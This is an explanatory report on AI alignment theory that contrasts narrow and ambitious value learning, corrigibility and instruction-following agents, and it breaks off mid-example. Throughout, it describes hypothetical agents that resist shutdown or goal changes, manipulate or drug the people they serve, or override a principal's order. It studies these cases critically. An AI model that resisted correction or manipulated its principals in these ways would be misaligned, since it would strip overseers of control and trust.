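# Narrow versus ambitious value learning: how much must a corrigible AI agent know about what people want?

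## What an agent could learn about the people it serves

Value learning is the part of AI safety research that studies how an AI system could find out what people want from what they say, do and approve of. In the older approach, a programmer wrote the goal down in advance. But nobody manages to write down everything they care about, and a capable system that pursues the written goal can produce a result that nobody wanted. Researchers who turned to learning soon disagreed over how much a system needed to learn. Some aimed at all of a person's values. Others suspected that a system could be useful and safe with a far more modest grasp of what someone was trying to get done, provided that it kept accepting correction from that person.

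### Principals and corrigible agents

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of some goal, and a *principal* is a person whose instructions and corrections the agent should follow. Economists use the same terms for, say, an estate agent and the house seller they act for. Real AI systems tend to have more than one principal. When Anthropic presented its new constitution for its Claude models in 2026, it named three kinds: itself, the "operators" who build products on its models, and the end users. Their wishes can conflict, and how an agent should weigh them is a separate, hard question. Most of the theory leaves it out and assumes one agent with one principal.

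*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives a technical sense to the word *corrigible*, which ordinarily means open to correction. A corrigible agent tolerates, and ideally helps with, its programmers' efforts to change it or turn it off. It does not deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure such as the shutdown button breaks, it repairs the fault or at least reports it. It also stays correctable over time and ensures that any agents it builds are correctable too. Soares and colleagues had to spell out these conditions because an agent that maximises almost any quantity will usually get more of it if it stays switched on and its goal stays the same, which gives it a reason to resist being turned off or changed.

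Later writers have defined corrigibility both more broadly and more narrowly. In a 2017 essay also called *Corrigibility*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the word in the broadest sense he could. His corrigible AI helps people discover whether they built the right system, keeps them informed, helps them clarify their own preferences and leaves them in control of their resources. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), a machine-learning paper, has a narrower definition, on which a goal is corrigible if it allows changes that people request through designated channels. This report uses a definition between the two, on which a corrigible agent accepts, and helps with, its principals' attempts to correct, redirect or shut it down. Corrigibility is attractive partly because nobody has to settle what is good first. Nayebi (2026) presents it as a more neutral target than a specification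 of all human value, because people can still stop and alter a corrigible system that has gone wrong.

A deferential agent still has to learn about its principal, because orders leave out most of what the principal wants. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training AI models whose one overriding aim is to keep their principals able to guide and correct them, and it explains the idea through short stories. An agent asked for a cup of coffee should check that the cup won't burn the principal and that nobody will mind it taking the coffee, then fetch it. An agent asked to maximise company profits should first ask what period to consider and what limits there are on its methods. In another story, the agent finds the refrigerator door open and the food getting warm. The principal may have left the door open on purpose, but the agent shuts it because the food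 can be warmed later and spoilage can't be undone. It then tells the principal what it did.

In the pantry story, the principal orders the agent to throw out all the food in the pantry, and the agent instead gives the tins that are still in date to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this as a failure because the agent replaced the principal's purpose with its own. The verdict is debatable, since many people who gave that order would be glad of the food bank, and the agent could have settled the matter by asking first. The agent must go beyond the words of the order in the coffee story but not in the pantry story. To tell the two cases apart, it needs some idea of the principal's *immediate intent*, meaning what the principal is trying to get done with the present request.

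### Goals, reward functions and inference from behaviour

An *instrumental goal* is something wanted as a means to something else, like a train ticket. A *terminal goal*, or ultimate value, is something wanted for its own sake, like the company of the friend the ticket lets you visit. Most of what people do in a day serves instrumental goals, often several layers of them. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano pictures someone choosing a move in a chess game. They think castling looks best, and they also want to keep their bishop, win the game, have people respect their research team, and ultimately live a fulfilling life. Each preference serves the next. There are also lower-level preferences, about the steps of thinking that produce the move. Christiano conceded that it was unclear exactly which of these preferences counted as "narrow", or at which level learning becomes feasible.

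Researchers often represent goals with a *reward function*, a rule that gives each situation a number for how good it is. In reinforcement learning, a standard way of training AI systems, the system tries out actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn the highest total. Some authors speak of a utility function, which plays the same role in this debate. The result depends on whether the numbers match what people meant. Soares and colleagues recall an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers, which counted as a success by the researchers' measure. Small errors like this in hand-written rewards are the main reason for trying to learn the reward function from people.

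*Inverse reinforcement learning* does this by inferring a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. In a 2020 episode of AXRP, an AI safety podcast, the host Daniel Filan suggested to the researcher Rohin Shah that working out what people are trying to do also requires working out how they are trying to do it, and Shah agreed. The agent therefore needs a *human model*, a set of assumptions about how a person's wants and beliefs produce their choices. Suppose a commuter takes the long road to work every morning. An observer who assumes that she knows all the roads will conclude that she likes the drive. If she takes it only because she has never heard of a new bridge that shortens the trip, that conclusion is wrong, and watching her for another hundred mornings will only make the observer surer of it. The observer's model is *misspecified*, meaning that its assumptions rule out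 the truth, so more data does not correct it.

### Two ends of a spectrum

Christiano's 2015 essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, on the website Arbital, drew the contrast that gives the subject its name. Christiano observed that people who say they want an AI that learns what they want and helps them get it can mean very different things. At the ambitious extreme, the AI learns a person's preferences about the very long term. If the person died tomorrow, it could go on pursuing their goals, and if humanity vanished, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation that people would have wanted. At the narrow extreme, the AI learns the person's smaller, immediate aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug in a program without introducing new ones.

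Christiano does not take the appointment example further, but suppose a woman asks for a Tuesday appointment with her accountant. The narrow agent looks for a time when both are free. It avoids nine o'clock because a colleague would have to cover for her, even though she never mentioned colleagues. If that Tuesday is a public holiday, it tells her, because Christiano allows the narrow learner to fix mistakes that the person would recognize as soon as someone pointed them out. If every free hour would inconvenience someone, it asks her which inconvenience matters more.

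An agent at the ambitious end considers the appointment in light of her whole life. It may infer that she sees the accountant to keep a business going, that the business makes her miserable, and that closing it would better serve her ultimate values. It could then leave Tuesday empty, or begin a plan of several years that doesn't involve the accountant. Christiano makes the general point that such an AI might pursue subgoals radically different from the person's own over months and years. If the agent has read her correctly, she ends up better off than she would have been alone. If it has misread her, she loses much more than an appointment, and on Tuesday morning she can hardly tell which has happened. On an ordinary day, though, both agents would probably just book the accountant.

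An agent can know someone's ultimate values and still defer to her. It could know that the business makes her miserable and still book the appointment, perhaps with a remark. But learning about people does not make an agent defer to them. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to steer it by telling it when they are unhappy. Such an agent would have good reason to study people closely, for instance to find out whether opiates or stimulants please them more. It would also resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

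Ambitious value learning, as Shah (2018) explains in *What is ambitious value learning?*, aims to find a utility function that captures what humans care about, so that an AI system that maximises it can improve the world more than people could by themselves. But people give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and Christiano doubted that there is always a single fact about what someone wants. The AI must also extrapolate what it learned about a person's wants to unfamiliar situations, including technologies that do not exist yet and questions of population ethics, such as how many people there should be. It is not obvious that unlimited data and computing power would help. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano supposes that an AI already has a complete table of what a person would do after any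 sequence of observations, and needs to find only a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considered even this problem wide open. People make mistakes, and the table does not mark them, so an AI that reproduced it perfectly would do only as well as the person.

### What "narrow" means

The word "narrow" has since taken on other meanings. Christiano used it in 2015 to describe the kind of goal to be learned, meaning instrumental goals and subgoals but not terminal goals. Shah (2019), in *What is narrow value learning?*, defined narrow value learning by its scope, as producing the behaviour people want in some domain without any expectation that it will carry over to novel circumstances. Imitation counts, although a system that copies its supervisor can do no better than the supervisor. Learning from a supervisor's judgements of behaviour also counts, and it can take a system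 past human performance because people can often recognise a good result that they could not have produced. By this definition, nearly all the work on inverse reinforcement learning up to then was narrow.

Shah's kind of narrowness is a matter of degree. He ranks systems by the range of situations they handle well, from one that learns which foods a person likes to one that understands a person's life goals and helps achieve them. A system that behaved well in every possible situation would come close to the ambitious ideal. Christiano's kind of narrow learning does not become ambitious by covering more situations. An agent could know a person's instrumental goals at work, at home and on holiday and still have learned nothing about the ultimate goals they serve.

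A third sense of *narrow* concerns time. In *Act based agents*, Christiano grouped several designs together because they all dealt with the "short-term instrumental preferences" of their users, and for a while he treated short-term and narrow as interchangeable. Wei Dai (2019), in *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, which discusses a training scheme of Christiano's, notes that Christiano later stopped doing this. Dai also notes that by "preferences" Christiano usually means *preferences-on-reflection*, what a person would want after thinking long and well with better information, rather than *preferences-as-elicited*, what the person says or shows they want when asked now. An agent concerned only with next week can therefore still face a difficult inference, if it has to work out what its principal would want for next week after a great deal of thought.

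The senses come apart easily, as a few ordinary goals show.

| Goal | Instrumental or terminal | Domain | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting an appointment for Tuesday | Instrumental | One | Days |
| Eating food one likes the taste of | Terminal | One | A lifetime |
| Gaining resources and influence | Instrumental | Nearly all | Years |
| Being free of pain this minute | Terminal | Nearly all | Minutes |

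In the comments under Shah's post, a reader pointed out that the two definitions of narrow value learning cover different systems. If the term means good behaviour in a domain, it includes systems that merely copy a person's actions, and also approval-directed agents, which take whatever action the user would most approve of. If it means learning instrumental goals, it excludes both. Christiano's list on Arbital does treat imitation learners, approval-directed agents and narrow value learners as separate kinds of system. Shah agreed that the definitions differed and said he had reused the term on purpose, since it felt to him that "they are both pointing at the same thing". He accepted that the first definition includes both kinds of system, but was unsure that the second excludes them. He thought a copying system good enough to work well in a domain would have to learn the instrumental goals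 and values that apply there.

Shah's reply is more persuasive for broad domains than for small ones. A program that copies a receptionist's habits might handle months of routine bookings without any internal representation of the goal of avoiding inconvenience. It would fail at the first kind of calendar conflict the receptionist had never handled. Having learned the goal would help there, and broader domains contain more such conflicts. So the two definitions describe quite different systems for a single routine task, but more similar ones as tasks become more varied.

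From here on, this report uses *narrow value learning* in Christiano's original sense, which is learning the subgoals and instrumental goals that a person is now pursuing, in order to help with them. This covers more than immediate intent. It includes the woman's wish to spare her colleagues, for example, which was not part of her request. *Ambitious value learning* means learning a person's ultimate values well enough to act on them in any situation, without further guidance. Where learning is limited by domain or time, this report says so instead of calling it narrow.

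Christiano called the narrow approach "relatively tractable" and thought it would take people further than it first appears, while granting that it might fall short of the problem they ultimately care about. Whether the narrow task is easier or safer remains open. People make mistakes about everyday plans as well as about how to live, an agent's model of them can be wrong in either case, and even a small request can arise in unprecedented circumstances. The narrow task is easier only to the extent that these difficulties are smaller for smaller aims. As for safety, a wrong guess about an appointment does little harm only if the principal notices it while she can still undo it and says so, and the agent understands her well enough to recognise her complaint as a correction.

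## The case for learning only immediate aims

Christiano raised the most obvious doubt about the narrow approach in the 2015 Arbital essay that introduced the contrast. He granted that a clever enough machine will make far better long-term plans than people can, and that people will eventually want to use them. An agent that pursues only the subgoals its principal already has seems to leave most of that ability unused. Christiano still thought AI safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss such agents. He expected narrow value learning to make even superintelligent systems much easier to control, though he admitted that nobody yet understood the connection well. His three arguments concern instrumental goals, deliberation, and what people can do with good assistants.

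### Goals that almost everyone has

Instrumental goals can be much larger than making an appointment. Christiano's examples include staying in control of the AI systems one uses, acquiring resources and influence, and better understanding the world and what one wants. These help with nearly any ultimate aim, so an agent can pursue them without knowing what the aim is. He thought that a value learner might robustly learn such goals and then pursue them with all its ingenuity. Suppose the woman who wanted a Tuesday appointment with her accountant asks her agent to make her business financially sound. The agent may find customers and savings she would never have thought of, while she decides how to use the money. An AI with its own goals would also need money and influence, so the narrow agent need not fall far behind it.

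The agent also does not have to resolve the conflicting intuitions or plan for the unfamiliar futures that make ambitious value learning so hard, because it can keep asking its user what she wants as circumstances change.

This approach does need a sound concept of "meaningful control", as Christiano acknowledged. Many cases are clear. An agent that locks the woman out of her bank account, for example, has taken control away from her. But suppose it gives her forty contracts a day and she signs them all without understanding any. She can stop signing whenever she likes, yet she probably couldn't run the business for a week without the agent. Reasonable people would disagree about whether she is in control, so some of the trouble with ultimate values remains. It is less serious here, though, because an agent that is unsure whether she is in control can explain more and do less, which usually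 does little harm.

### Means, ends and a restaurant kitchen

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, argue that single-minded pursuit is a feature of terminal goals. This matters because an agent that uses all its ingenuity to gather money and influence sounds like the machine that safety researchers fear. They imagine someone whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. This person doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is out. But there is no cocoa powder in the cupboard, so buying some becomes an instrumental goal, and during that errand a melted oven or smashed eggs would matter a great deal. The errand therefore has an unstated limit, which is not to spoil the other things the cake depends on.

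A chef who cares only about a restaurant's long-term success bakes a cake for one customer without knowing what tomorrow's customers will order, and so has reason to save any ingredient or tool that a future dish might need. The chef also has reason to put leftover eggs back where the other chefs will look for them. Clean plates, counter space and money help with almost every job in the kitchen, so this chef keeps them free for the others, whereas a chef for whom the cake was a terminal goal would grab them all at the start. Wentworth and Lorell observe that a chef who bakes for the restaurant's sake, taking care not to disrupt other people's plans and being open about their own, behaves much like a corrigible agent.

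In value learning, too, an agent that learns the woman wants money as a means has a reason not to wreck her health or her friendships to get it, even if it has no idea what she wants the money for. If it treats the money as an end, it loses that reason. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy construct a simple example in which even a slight confusion of the two leads to severe misalignment.

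Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether an agent needs a terminal goal at all. Its highest goals could be like instrumental ones, so that it always avoids interfering with the subgoals that most people share. They offer this as a research idea and suggest experiments, such as training a system to work alongside many copies of itself, but report none.

Readers of the essay found gaps in it. One pointed out that the chefs all serve the same restaurant, which is reason enough for them to be open with one another, and Wentworth and Lorell themselves allow that such a chef might not mind harming a taxi driver in another city. The same reader predicted that an agent with only instrumental goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The reply was that it would build such things only where they did not interfere with other plans, which leaves open whose plans count. Another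 reader described a night in the woods when a friend played loud dance music. The rest of the party thought it was harmless because nobody else was around for hundreds of metres, but the reader was thinking of the squirrels and pigeons in the trees. Another gap is that in war or policing, other people are trying to defeat the agent's plans, so it gains by being secretive and seizing resources early.

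Some of these objections are weaker if the agent has a principal. One commenter thought that fixed limits tend to either fail or stop an agent from doing anything, but noted that a corrigible agent can ask its principal whenever a plan looks unusually hard to reverse. An agent that works for the woman also shares her goals in roughly the way the chefs share the restaurant's. But this is true only if training has produced an agent that seeks money as a means to whatever she wants it for, and nobody in the exchange showed how to do that.

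### How rough an understanding will do

Training will also leave the agent with a partly wrong picture of its principal. In the second Arbital essay, Christiano argued that *act-based* agents, his term for agents that act on a user's short-term preferences, can tolerate this. It takes only "the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that the user would not kill themselves, would not approve of being killed, and does not need to be killed for any current purpose. He thought a catastrophe would require the designers to be badly wrong about what people want, or wrong about the whole framework.

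He compared this to a crater. The correct interpretation of a person's preferences is at the centre, surrounded by a wide region of incorrect ones that are still good enough, because an agent that holds any of them will ask the user what to do and will not manipulate the user. Christiano also believed that such agents move towards the centre over time, which is a separate claim about correction. An ambitious agent has less room for error. If it slightly overrates comfort against achievement and then plans the next thirty years of the woman's life without consulting her, that small mistake affects everything it does.

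The argument depends on bad outcomes being obvious, and killing is the easiest case. Suppose instead that the woman asks for lower costs, and the agent signs a cheap contract that leaves her dependent on a single supplier three years later. An agent with only a vague understanding of people would see no problem, since plenty of sensible owners would sign. So the argument works well for ruling out the worst actions, but much less well for ruling out slow losses that look reasonable at each step.

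### Why the wish to stay in control counts as an immediate aim

Two years later Christiano applied the same idea to the off switch. Soares and colleagues had started from agents that maximise some quantity over the long run and looked for ways to remove their reason to resist shutdown. Christiano's *Corrigibility* essay starts from an agent that already acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including her preferences about the agent itself. A woman who has asked her agent for a Tuesday appointment also wants, at that moment, to hear the truth from it and to be able to stop it. When she presses the button, the agent turns off because she prefers that, so it needs no special mechanism or carefully balanced incentive. By the same reasoning, if she would rather it didn't protect its present goals from modification, it has no reason to protect them.

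Christiano contrasted this with an agent that is meant to share the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only because correction serves those values. If its idea of the values is slightly off, it and the overseer become adversaries. An agent convinced that the woman's happiness requires closing the business would see her attempt to stop it as an obstacle to her happiness. An act-based agent could be just as wrong about the business and still correctly predict that she wants the button to work.

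Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the paper with Soares and colleagues, had suggested that this prediction seems easy only from a human point of view. Christiano answered that it is objectively easy, because judging whether a described plan would mislead someone is simpler than inventing a plan that deceives them. An agent capable of the deception should therefore also be able to predict the objection, and more capable agents should predict it better. He limited the claim to situations like those the agent met in training, and set aside whether the learned predictor is reliable outside them. For that he looked to adversarial training, in which people deliberately search for cases that make a system fail and train it on them. This exclusion leaves out a lot, because an agent powerful enough for the off switch to matter will often face unfamiliar situations.

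A further difficulty is that Christiano meant preferences-on-reflection. A user often can't tell whether she is in control or well informed, so her present opinion is a poor standard for either. But an agent that followed her preferences-on-reflection would have a reason to ignore the shutdown button if it concluded, rightly or wrongly, that she would on reflection want it to keep running. Soares and colleagues would not call that agent corrigible. In 2019 Christiano accepted that an act-based agent is corrigible only if people would want it to be after reflection, and added that it may be wise to enforce corrigibility anyway as a safeguard. He expected that an agent that understood people well enough to follow this debate would be right, on average, when it chose not to defer.

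That concession weakens the original argument, which was persuasive because "she wants it to stop when she presses the button" is so easy to predict. That is a fact about what she wants now, and what she would want after long thought is much harder to predict. Requiring the agent to defer to the button in every case lets it rely on the easier prediction, but it will then sometimes obey her when, after thinking it over, she would have wanted to be overruled.

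### Gathering resources for people who have not made up their minds

People who put off their hardest choices still need to maintain their influence over the future in the meantime. An AI with a fixed long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, can start gathering what it needs at once. People could keep pace with it if what Christiano named the *strategy-stealing assumption* in 2019 is true. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) could use to influence the long-run future, there is an analogous strategy that people could use to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from game theory, where the second player in certain games can't have a winning strategy because the first player could take it over and win with it.

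Suppose unaligned AIs hold 1 per cent of the world's resources and people hold the other 99. If people formed ninety-nine equal groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AIs, then by symmetry each group should end up with about as much as the AIs do, and people would keep about 99 per cent between them.

Influence is flexible when its owner can use it for many different purposes. Most of what a paperclip maker would do in its early decades, such as earning money and building computers, would be useful to anyone, so a narrow agent can do the same things for its principal without making paperclips. Christiano's agent looks directly for plans that help with a wide variety of long-term goals, without first devising a paperclip plan and converting it. It could do this even if it knew nothing about its user's particular goals. The short-term preferences he has in mind can therefore be broad,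 closer to a request for money and the user's continued control of the company that makes it than to an instruction to start a car company.

Christiano looked for ways the assumption might fail. People might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. Wei Dai objected that they might also fail to realise which resources are worth having. In 2020 Christiano described the more general problem that training works best on things people can check. A paperclip maker can count paperclips, but nobody can tell from a set of measurements whether a plan has left people in a good position. He compared this to a company run entirely on quick experiments with easily measured results. Its code would become impossible to maintain, and it would lose its customers' goodwill and get into trouble with regulators. He feared that people who rely on such measures would lose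 to AIs that take everything into account.

Money and influence are useful for many goals, but the agent must also recognise a good position and tell its principal about it truthfully. This mostly requires understanding the world and reporting honestly, and only partly requires understanding the person. That supports narrow value learning as a theory of what to learn about people, though it doesn't make the agent any easier to build.

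### Deliberation without a known destination

If people are to settle their values later, they need a reliable way of thinking them through. Christiano's second argument of 2015 was that an agent can help with this without knowing what they will conclude. For example, someone comparing two pensions may forget about inflation. She doesn't want to forget it, and the agent can remind her without any view of how she ought to spend her old age. Christiano presumed that such errors generally conflict with what the person is trying to do while she deliberates, so an agent that understands her short-term aims can remove them. She could also have plenty of time, a large community of advisers and automated tools. The process could then define her values, so that an outcome is good to the extent that she would judge it good after extensive deliberation.

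Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worked this idea out in more detail in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They suppose that an AI can already answer plain questions truthfully about the futures it is considering. A person uses those answers to compare possible versions of herself a day from now, perhaps one from a future in which the AI locks the door tonight and one from a future in which it doesn't, and chooses the one she would rather hand her decisions to. If one of them has missed a meal, she will probably choose the other. That future self chooses a successor in the same way, and this repeats many times, with the AI predicting each choice. The last person in the chain judges what the AI should do now. The first person therefore has to judge only the next 24 hours, leaving the harder questions to later selves who have had time to grow wise enough to answer them.

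Christiano and his co-authors expected the AI to see that whatever the people in this chain come to want, they will be unhappy if they have no power to bring it about. They did not expect it to predict in any detail what the thousandth person would think. The AI can therefore keep people safe, acquire flexible influence for them, and use it once they have decided what they want. If no AI could gain influence over the far future, the AI could skip acquiring influence and attend to the present.

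Christiano, Cotra and Xu explicitly assumed that it is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI pursues complicated plans for influence. They also assumed that people are content with AI systems that mostly wait and meanwhile do the basics according to current moral views, and that the people in the chain of handovers are basically reasonable. Small errors at each handover could still add up. They replied that people already run the same risk when they decide each day what sort of person to be tomorrow.

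Ordinary life, however, doesn't usually include an opponent who can plan years ahead. *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives the example of a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer, that leads a viewer to devote herself to paperclips five years later. She would find nothing wrong if she reviewed her reasoning. The paper proposes comparing that future with the many others that seemed equally good to her beforehand, including those in which she saw a different advertisement. If she thinks paperclips pointless in nearly all of them, her conclusion in the remaining one deserves suspicion. But an unusual conclusion isn't always a corrupted one. If people could stay sane only in a particular kind of air, most possible atmospheres would slowly drive them mad, and the comparison would favour the mad conclusions. Christiano and his colleagues therefore added a presumption in favour of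 the conditions to which people are adapted. They thought the scheme plausible enough to pursue but said it needed much more work.

The argument depends on being able to tell a mistake in deliberation from a change of mind. Forgetting inflation is plainly a mistake. But if the woman gives up her religion halfway through a long reflection, she may have corrected an old error or made a new one. The agent can't tell which from her short-term aims, which were to think carefully and reach the truth. If it doesn't intervene, she may go wrong, but to intervene it needs an opinion about what she ought to conclude. The second argument works best for errors that she would admit to at once, and the narrow agent could correct those anyway.

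### Sophisticated plans made by people

The third argument, which Christiano called bootstrapping, is that people who have AI assistants can form and carry out very sophisticated plans, so it may be enough for the assistants to help with short-term goals. One could research a market for the woman, another could draft the contracts, and a third could check their work for flaws. None of them has to know the long-term plan, because she has it.

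For this approach to work, the user must be good at planning. Christiano thought the basic drawback of all act-based agents was that they have only as much foresight as their users, though he also thought this was part of what made them robust. Users have to be roughly the intellectual peers of their systems, which he thought was less demanding than it sounds. They can draw on every available technology, including other act-based agents, and can delegate decisions to people they trust, such as a company's engineers. They also need only come close to matching their systems. It would be fine if a person took a few days to understand and evaluate a decision that an AI made in a few seconds.

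That last allowance is more generous than it looks. A person who spends two days on each decision gets through about 180 in a year, while an agent that makes one every five seconds gets through more than six million. The person could examine only a tiny sample and would have to leave the rest to other agents, which may share the first one's blind spots. The sample might be enough if she could pick out the decisions that matter, but she would probably want an agent's help with that too. Christiano required the process to stay comprehensible, so the agent doesn't take an action if people can't understand how it helps them. Applied strictly, that rule protects people but slows the process considerably. It had to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable, when present thinking about AI would be obsolete.

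### Narrow learning as one step in training

In a 2019 discussion of the strategy-stealing assumption, Christiano described narrow value learning as an alternative to imitation or approval-direction within a larger training scheme, and said he did not expect it to produce a finished AI by itself. The larger scheme is *iterated distillation and amplification*. In the amplification step, a person works on a problem with many copies of the current AI, and together they do better than any of them could alone. In the distillation step, a new AI learns to do the team's work faster and with fewer resources. The person then works with copies of the new AI, and the cycle repeats.

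The distillation step could use imitation, approval or narrow value learning. Christiano did not intend any of these methods to make an agent more capable than its overseer. Agents improve because the overseer becomes stronger in each round. By the end, the AI that people use has learned from a smarter system, whose judgement about which resources are valuable should reflect whatever an unaligned AI would know. Christiano said that an agent trained by narrow value learning alone would probably not be both aligned and competitive (about as capable as an AI built without such restrictions), in which case the strategy-stealing argument would not apply to it.

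This account is more cautious than the 2015 essays, in which a value learner might use all its ingenuity to pursue control and resources and would not necessarily be at a significant disadvantage. In the later account, most of the ingenuity has to come from amplification. In 2020 Christiano doubted that even amplification would be enough, because he expected it eventually to run into knowledge that no team of people and AI assistants would produce, however many times the cycle ran. He still considered amplification the best concrete plan available.

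## The case for learning even less: following instructions or keeping people in control

Narrow value learning still requires an agent to work out which goals its principal is pursuing. Several researchers have looked for designs in which the agent needs to know less. Their agents would follow instructions, protect the principal's control or widen her options, and leave the goals to her.

### Doing what the principal says

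Seth Herd predicted that the builders of the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can reason and learn about any subject) would try to make it obey them, whether or not that was the wisest choice. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (Herd, 2024) proposed an agent whose only motive is to follow its principal's instructions as the principal meant them, an approach he also called "do what I mean and check". The agent learns what people tend to mean by their words through predicting text, as language models already do. Its designers then make carrying out that meaning its goal. Herd didn't want it to aim at being helpful, because it would then have to decide what "helpful" means.

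He explained it by describing a perfect employee. When the boss first asks for a set of reports, the employee says which reports they will prepare, where the information will come from and when they will finish. If the boss wants higher sales of one model, the employee doesn't get them by drawing customers away from another of the company's models, because the boss might not want that. Even if the employee is certain that the boss longs for a holiday, they won't arrange a month's cover without asking. If the boss orders a new European division, the employee brings back possible plans before committing to any, since each plan opens some opportunities and closes others.

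This employee doesn't act on the boss's longing for a holiday, a deeper want that an ambitious learner would serve. But to leave the other model's sales alone, they must at least suspect that the boss cares about those sales, and to know which plans to bring back, they need a sense of what the boss would mind. Without that sense, they would have to ask about everything, even the typeface of the reports. Herd's agent needs less knowledge of goals because it has a good estimate of its own uncertainty, but that estimate is still a judgement about the boss.

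The principal also uses the agent to find its faults. She instructs it to tell the truth, asks how it would interpret various commands, tells it to check before doing anything consequential, and repeats all this as it becomes more capable. Herd thought this could work if AI took months or years to go from near-human to superhuman ability, but that the risks might rule the scheme out if the change came quickly.

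By 2025 Herd had become more confident that developers would take this route and less confident that it would be easy. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (Herd, 2025) begins with an agent that cares only about its latest instruction, such as fetching coffee. This agent has a reason to resist shutdown or a change of goal, since either could keep it from fetching the coffee. Herd first proposed making the agent care most about following the next instruction, whatever that turns out to be. But this agent also has a reason to refuse shutdown, because it can't receive instructions once it is off. He then suggested attaching a ranked list of goals to every request: shut down if told to, then stay open to future instructions, then carry out the latest one. He admitted that this felt like a clumsy hack, though language models can already rank several goals fairly well. He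 also considered having the agent shut down whenever it thought the principal was likely enough to want that, but the agent would then have to guess again at what she wants.

Herd also worried about how the agent would know who its principal is, whether an order really comes from her and what to do if she dies. In 2025 skilled users could still trick language models into obeying forbidden requests, and Herd expected heavier training in obedience to make this worse. An obedient agent also carries out foolish or malicious orders, which becomes more dangerous as more people control such agents. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems as well as to obey, and Herd feared that a system with a memory would settle the conflicts between these goals in ways nobody could predict.

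A reader of the 2025 essay argued that instruction-following doesn't escape the difficulty of values, because people want an agent that does what they mean, and what they mean depends on what they value. Perfect instruction-following might therefore amount to having the principal's values. Herd conceded that following instructions perfectly would take a perfect understanding of those values, but replied that an instruction-follower tolerates mistakes much better than an agent that acts on its own picture of the principal's values, because the principal can explain what she means in as much detail as she likes and the agent can ask when it is unsure.

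Another reader doubted that there is always one right interpretation. A smoker who keeps failing to quit may really want to quit, so that each cigarette is a mistake, or may really want to smoke, so that each attempt to quit is a mistake. Following instructions has an advantage here, because an agent she sends out for cigarettes can buy them without deciding which she really wants. It loses that advantage if she told it that morning not to buy any even if she later asked for them.

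Herd's reply works for misunderstandings that the agent suspects or that the principal notices in time. It helps much less when the agent is confident and wrong, because the agent won't ask. In 2024 he estimated that language models understood what people meant more than 90 per cent of the time, but the remainder could still include quite a few of those cases.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

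Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks obedience should follow from something more basic. *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024), the first essay in a series, describes corrigibility as one simple property that produces obedience, caution, transparency and willingness to accept shutdown. CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target", the approach behind his later paper with Potham. Harms disagreed with Christiano, who expected corrigibility to emerge by itself from training an agent to satisfy people's short-term preferences.

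Obedience appears in this scheme because a command is one way a principal corrects an agent. In another of Potham and Harms's training stories, the principal asks for drawings of cats. The agent treats the lack of drawings as a mistake she is correcting, and reasons that ignoring her even once would take away some of her power. It checks for bad side effects, starts drawing, and warns her that the work will probably use up some of the art supplies.

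Harms wants corrigibility to be an AI's only goal because any other goal would compete with it for the same resources. For example, an AI that makes paperclips, with corrigibility as an added limit, could use spare time or money either to make more paperclips or to look for flaws in itself and report them. Harms argued that it will always have useful work of the second kind to do. An agent whose only goal is corrigibility never faces that trade-off.

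He gave two reasons for preferring this to "do what I mean". One is that Herd's target leaves too much unspecified. Suppose Alice sends her agent out for groceries, and it understands her correctly and has computing power to spare while it shops. "Do what I mean" gives it no clear guidance about what to think about, whereas a corrigible agent would use the spare computing power to look for ways to strengthen Alice's control over it.

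His other reason is a fear that training for obedience alone could produce agents that obey people while subtly manipulating them. An AI that wants to help someone get what she wants has a reason to make her want something easy. An AI that wants to adopt her desires as its own might even kill everyone and preserve a record of her brain, so that nobody could switch it off before it had learned those desires. Harms also imagined wishing on a Monday that he would want to exercise on Tuesday, but not trusting an AI to rearrange his neurons. An agent that acted on his wants might manipulate him into wanting to exercise anyway, while a corrigible agent would follow his instructions even if his mistrust were unjustified. Herd replied that his own agent should ask when someone's wishes are mixed like this, which considerably narrows the gap between the two proposals.

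An agent with no values of its own would not object to a vile order. In one of the training stories, the principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the agent refuses and offers accurate history instead. Potham and Harms count the refusal as a failure, but they also call for technical limits that would prevent certain harmful actions whatever the principal commanded. Whoever decides which harms those limits cover will need the values that the agent lacks.

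The corrigible agent still has to learn about Alice. In another example, Alice has written on her blog that ice cream cheers her up. She is sad, and her agent, which has grocery money left over because of a sale, believes she would buy ice cream if she were there. Harms asked what the corrigible agent should do, and how that differs from what an agent with all her values would do. That agent would presumably buy the ice cream. The corrigible agent would more likely bring the money home and tell her about it, because spending it would take a decision away from her. It can reach that answer without knowing whether ice cream is good for Alice, but it must know which decisions she would regard as hers.

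### A formula for power, and how it failed

Harms tried to define a principal's power mathematically. He wanted to measure whether a person's actions bring about what she wants, which is different from whether she gets it. In his example, Alice is a queen whose servants bring her food. On a scale from −100 to 100, she scores pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent.

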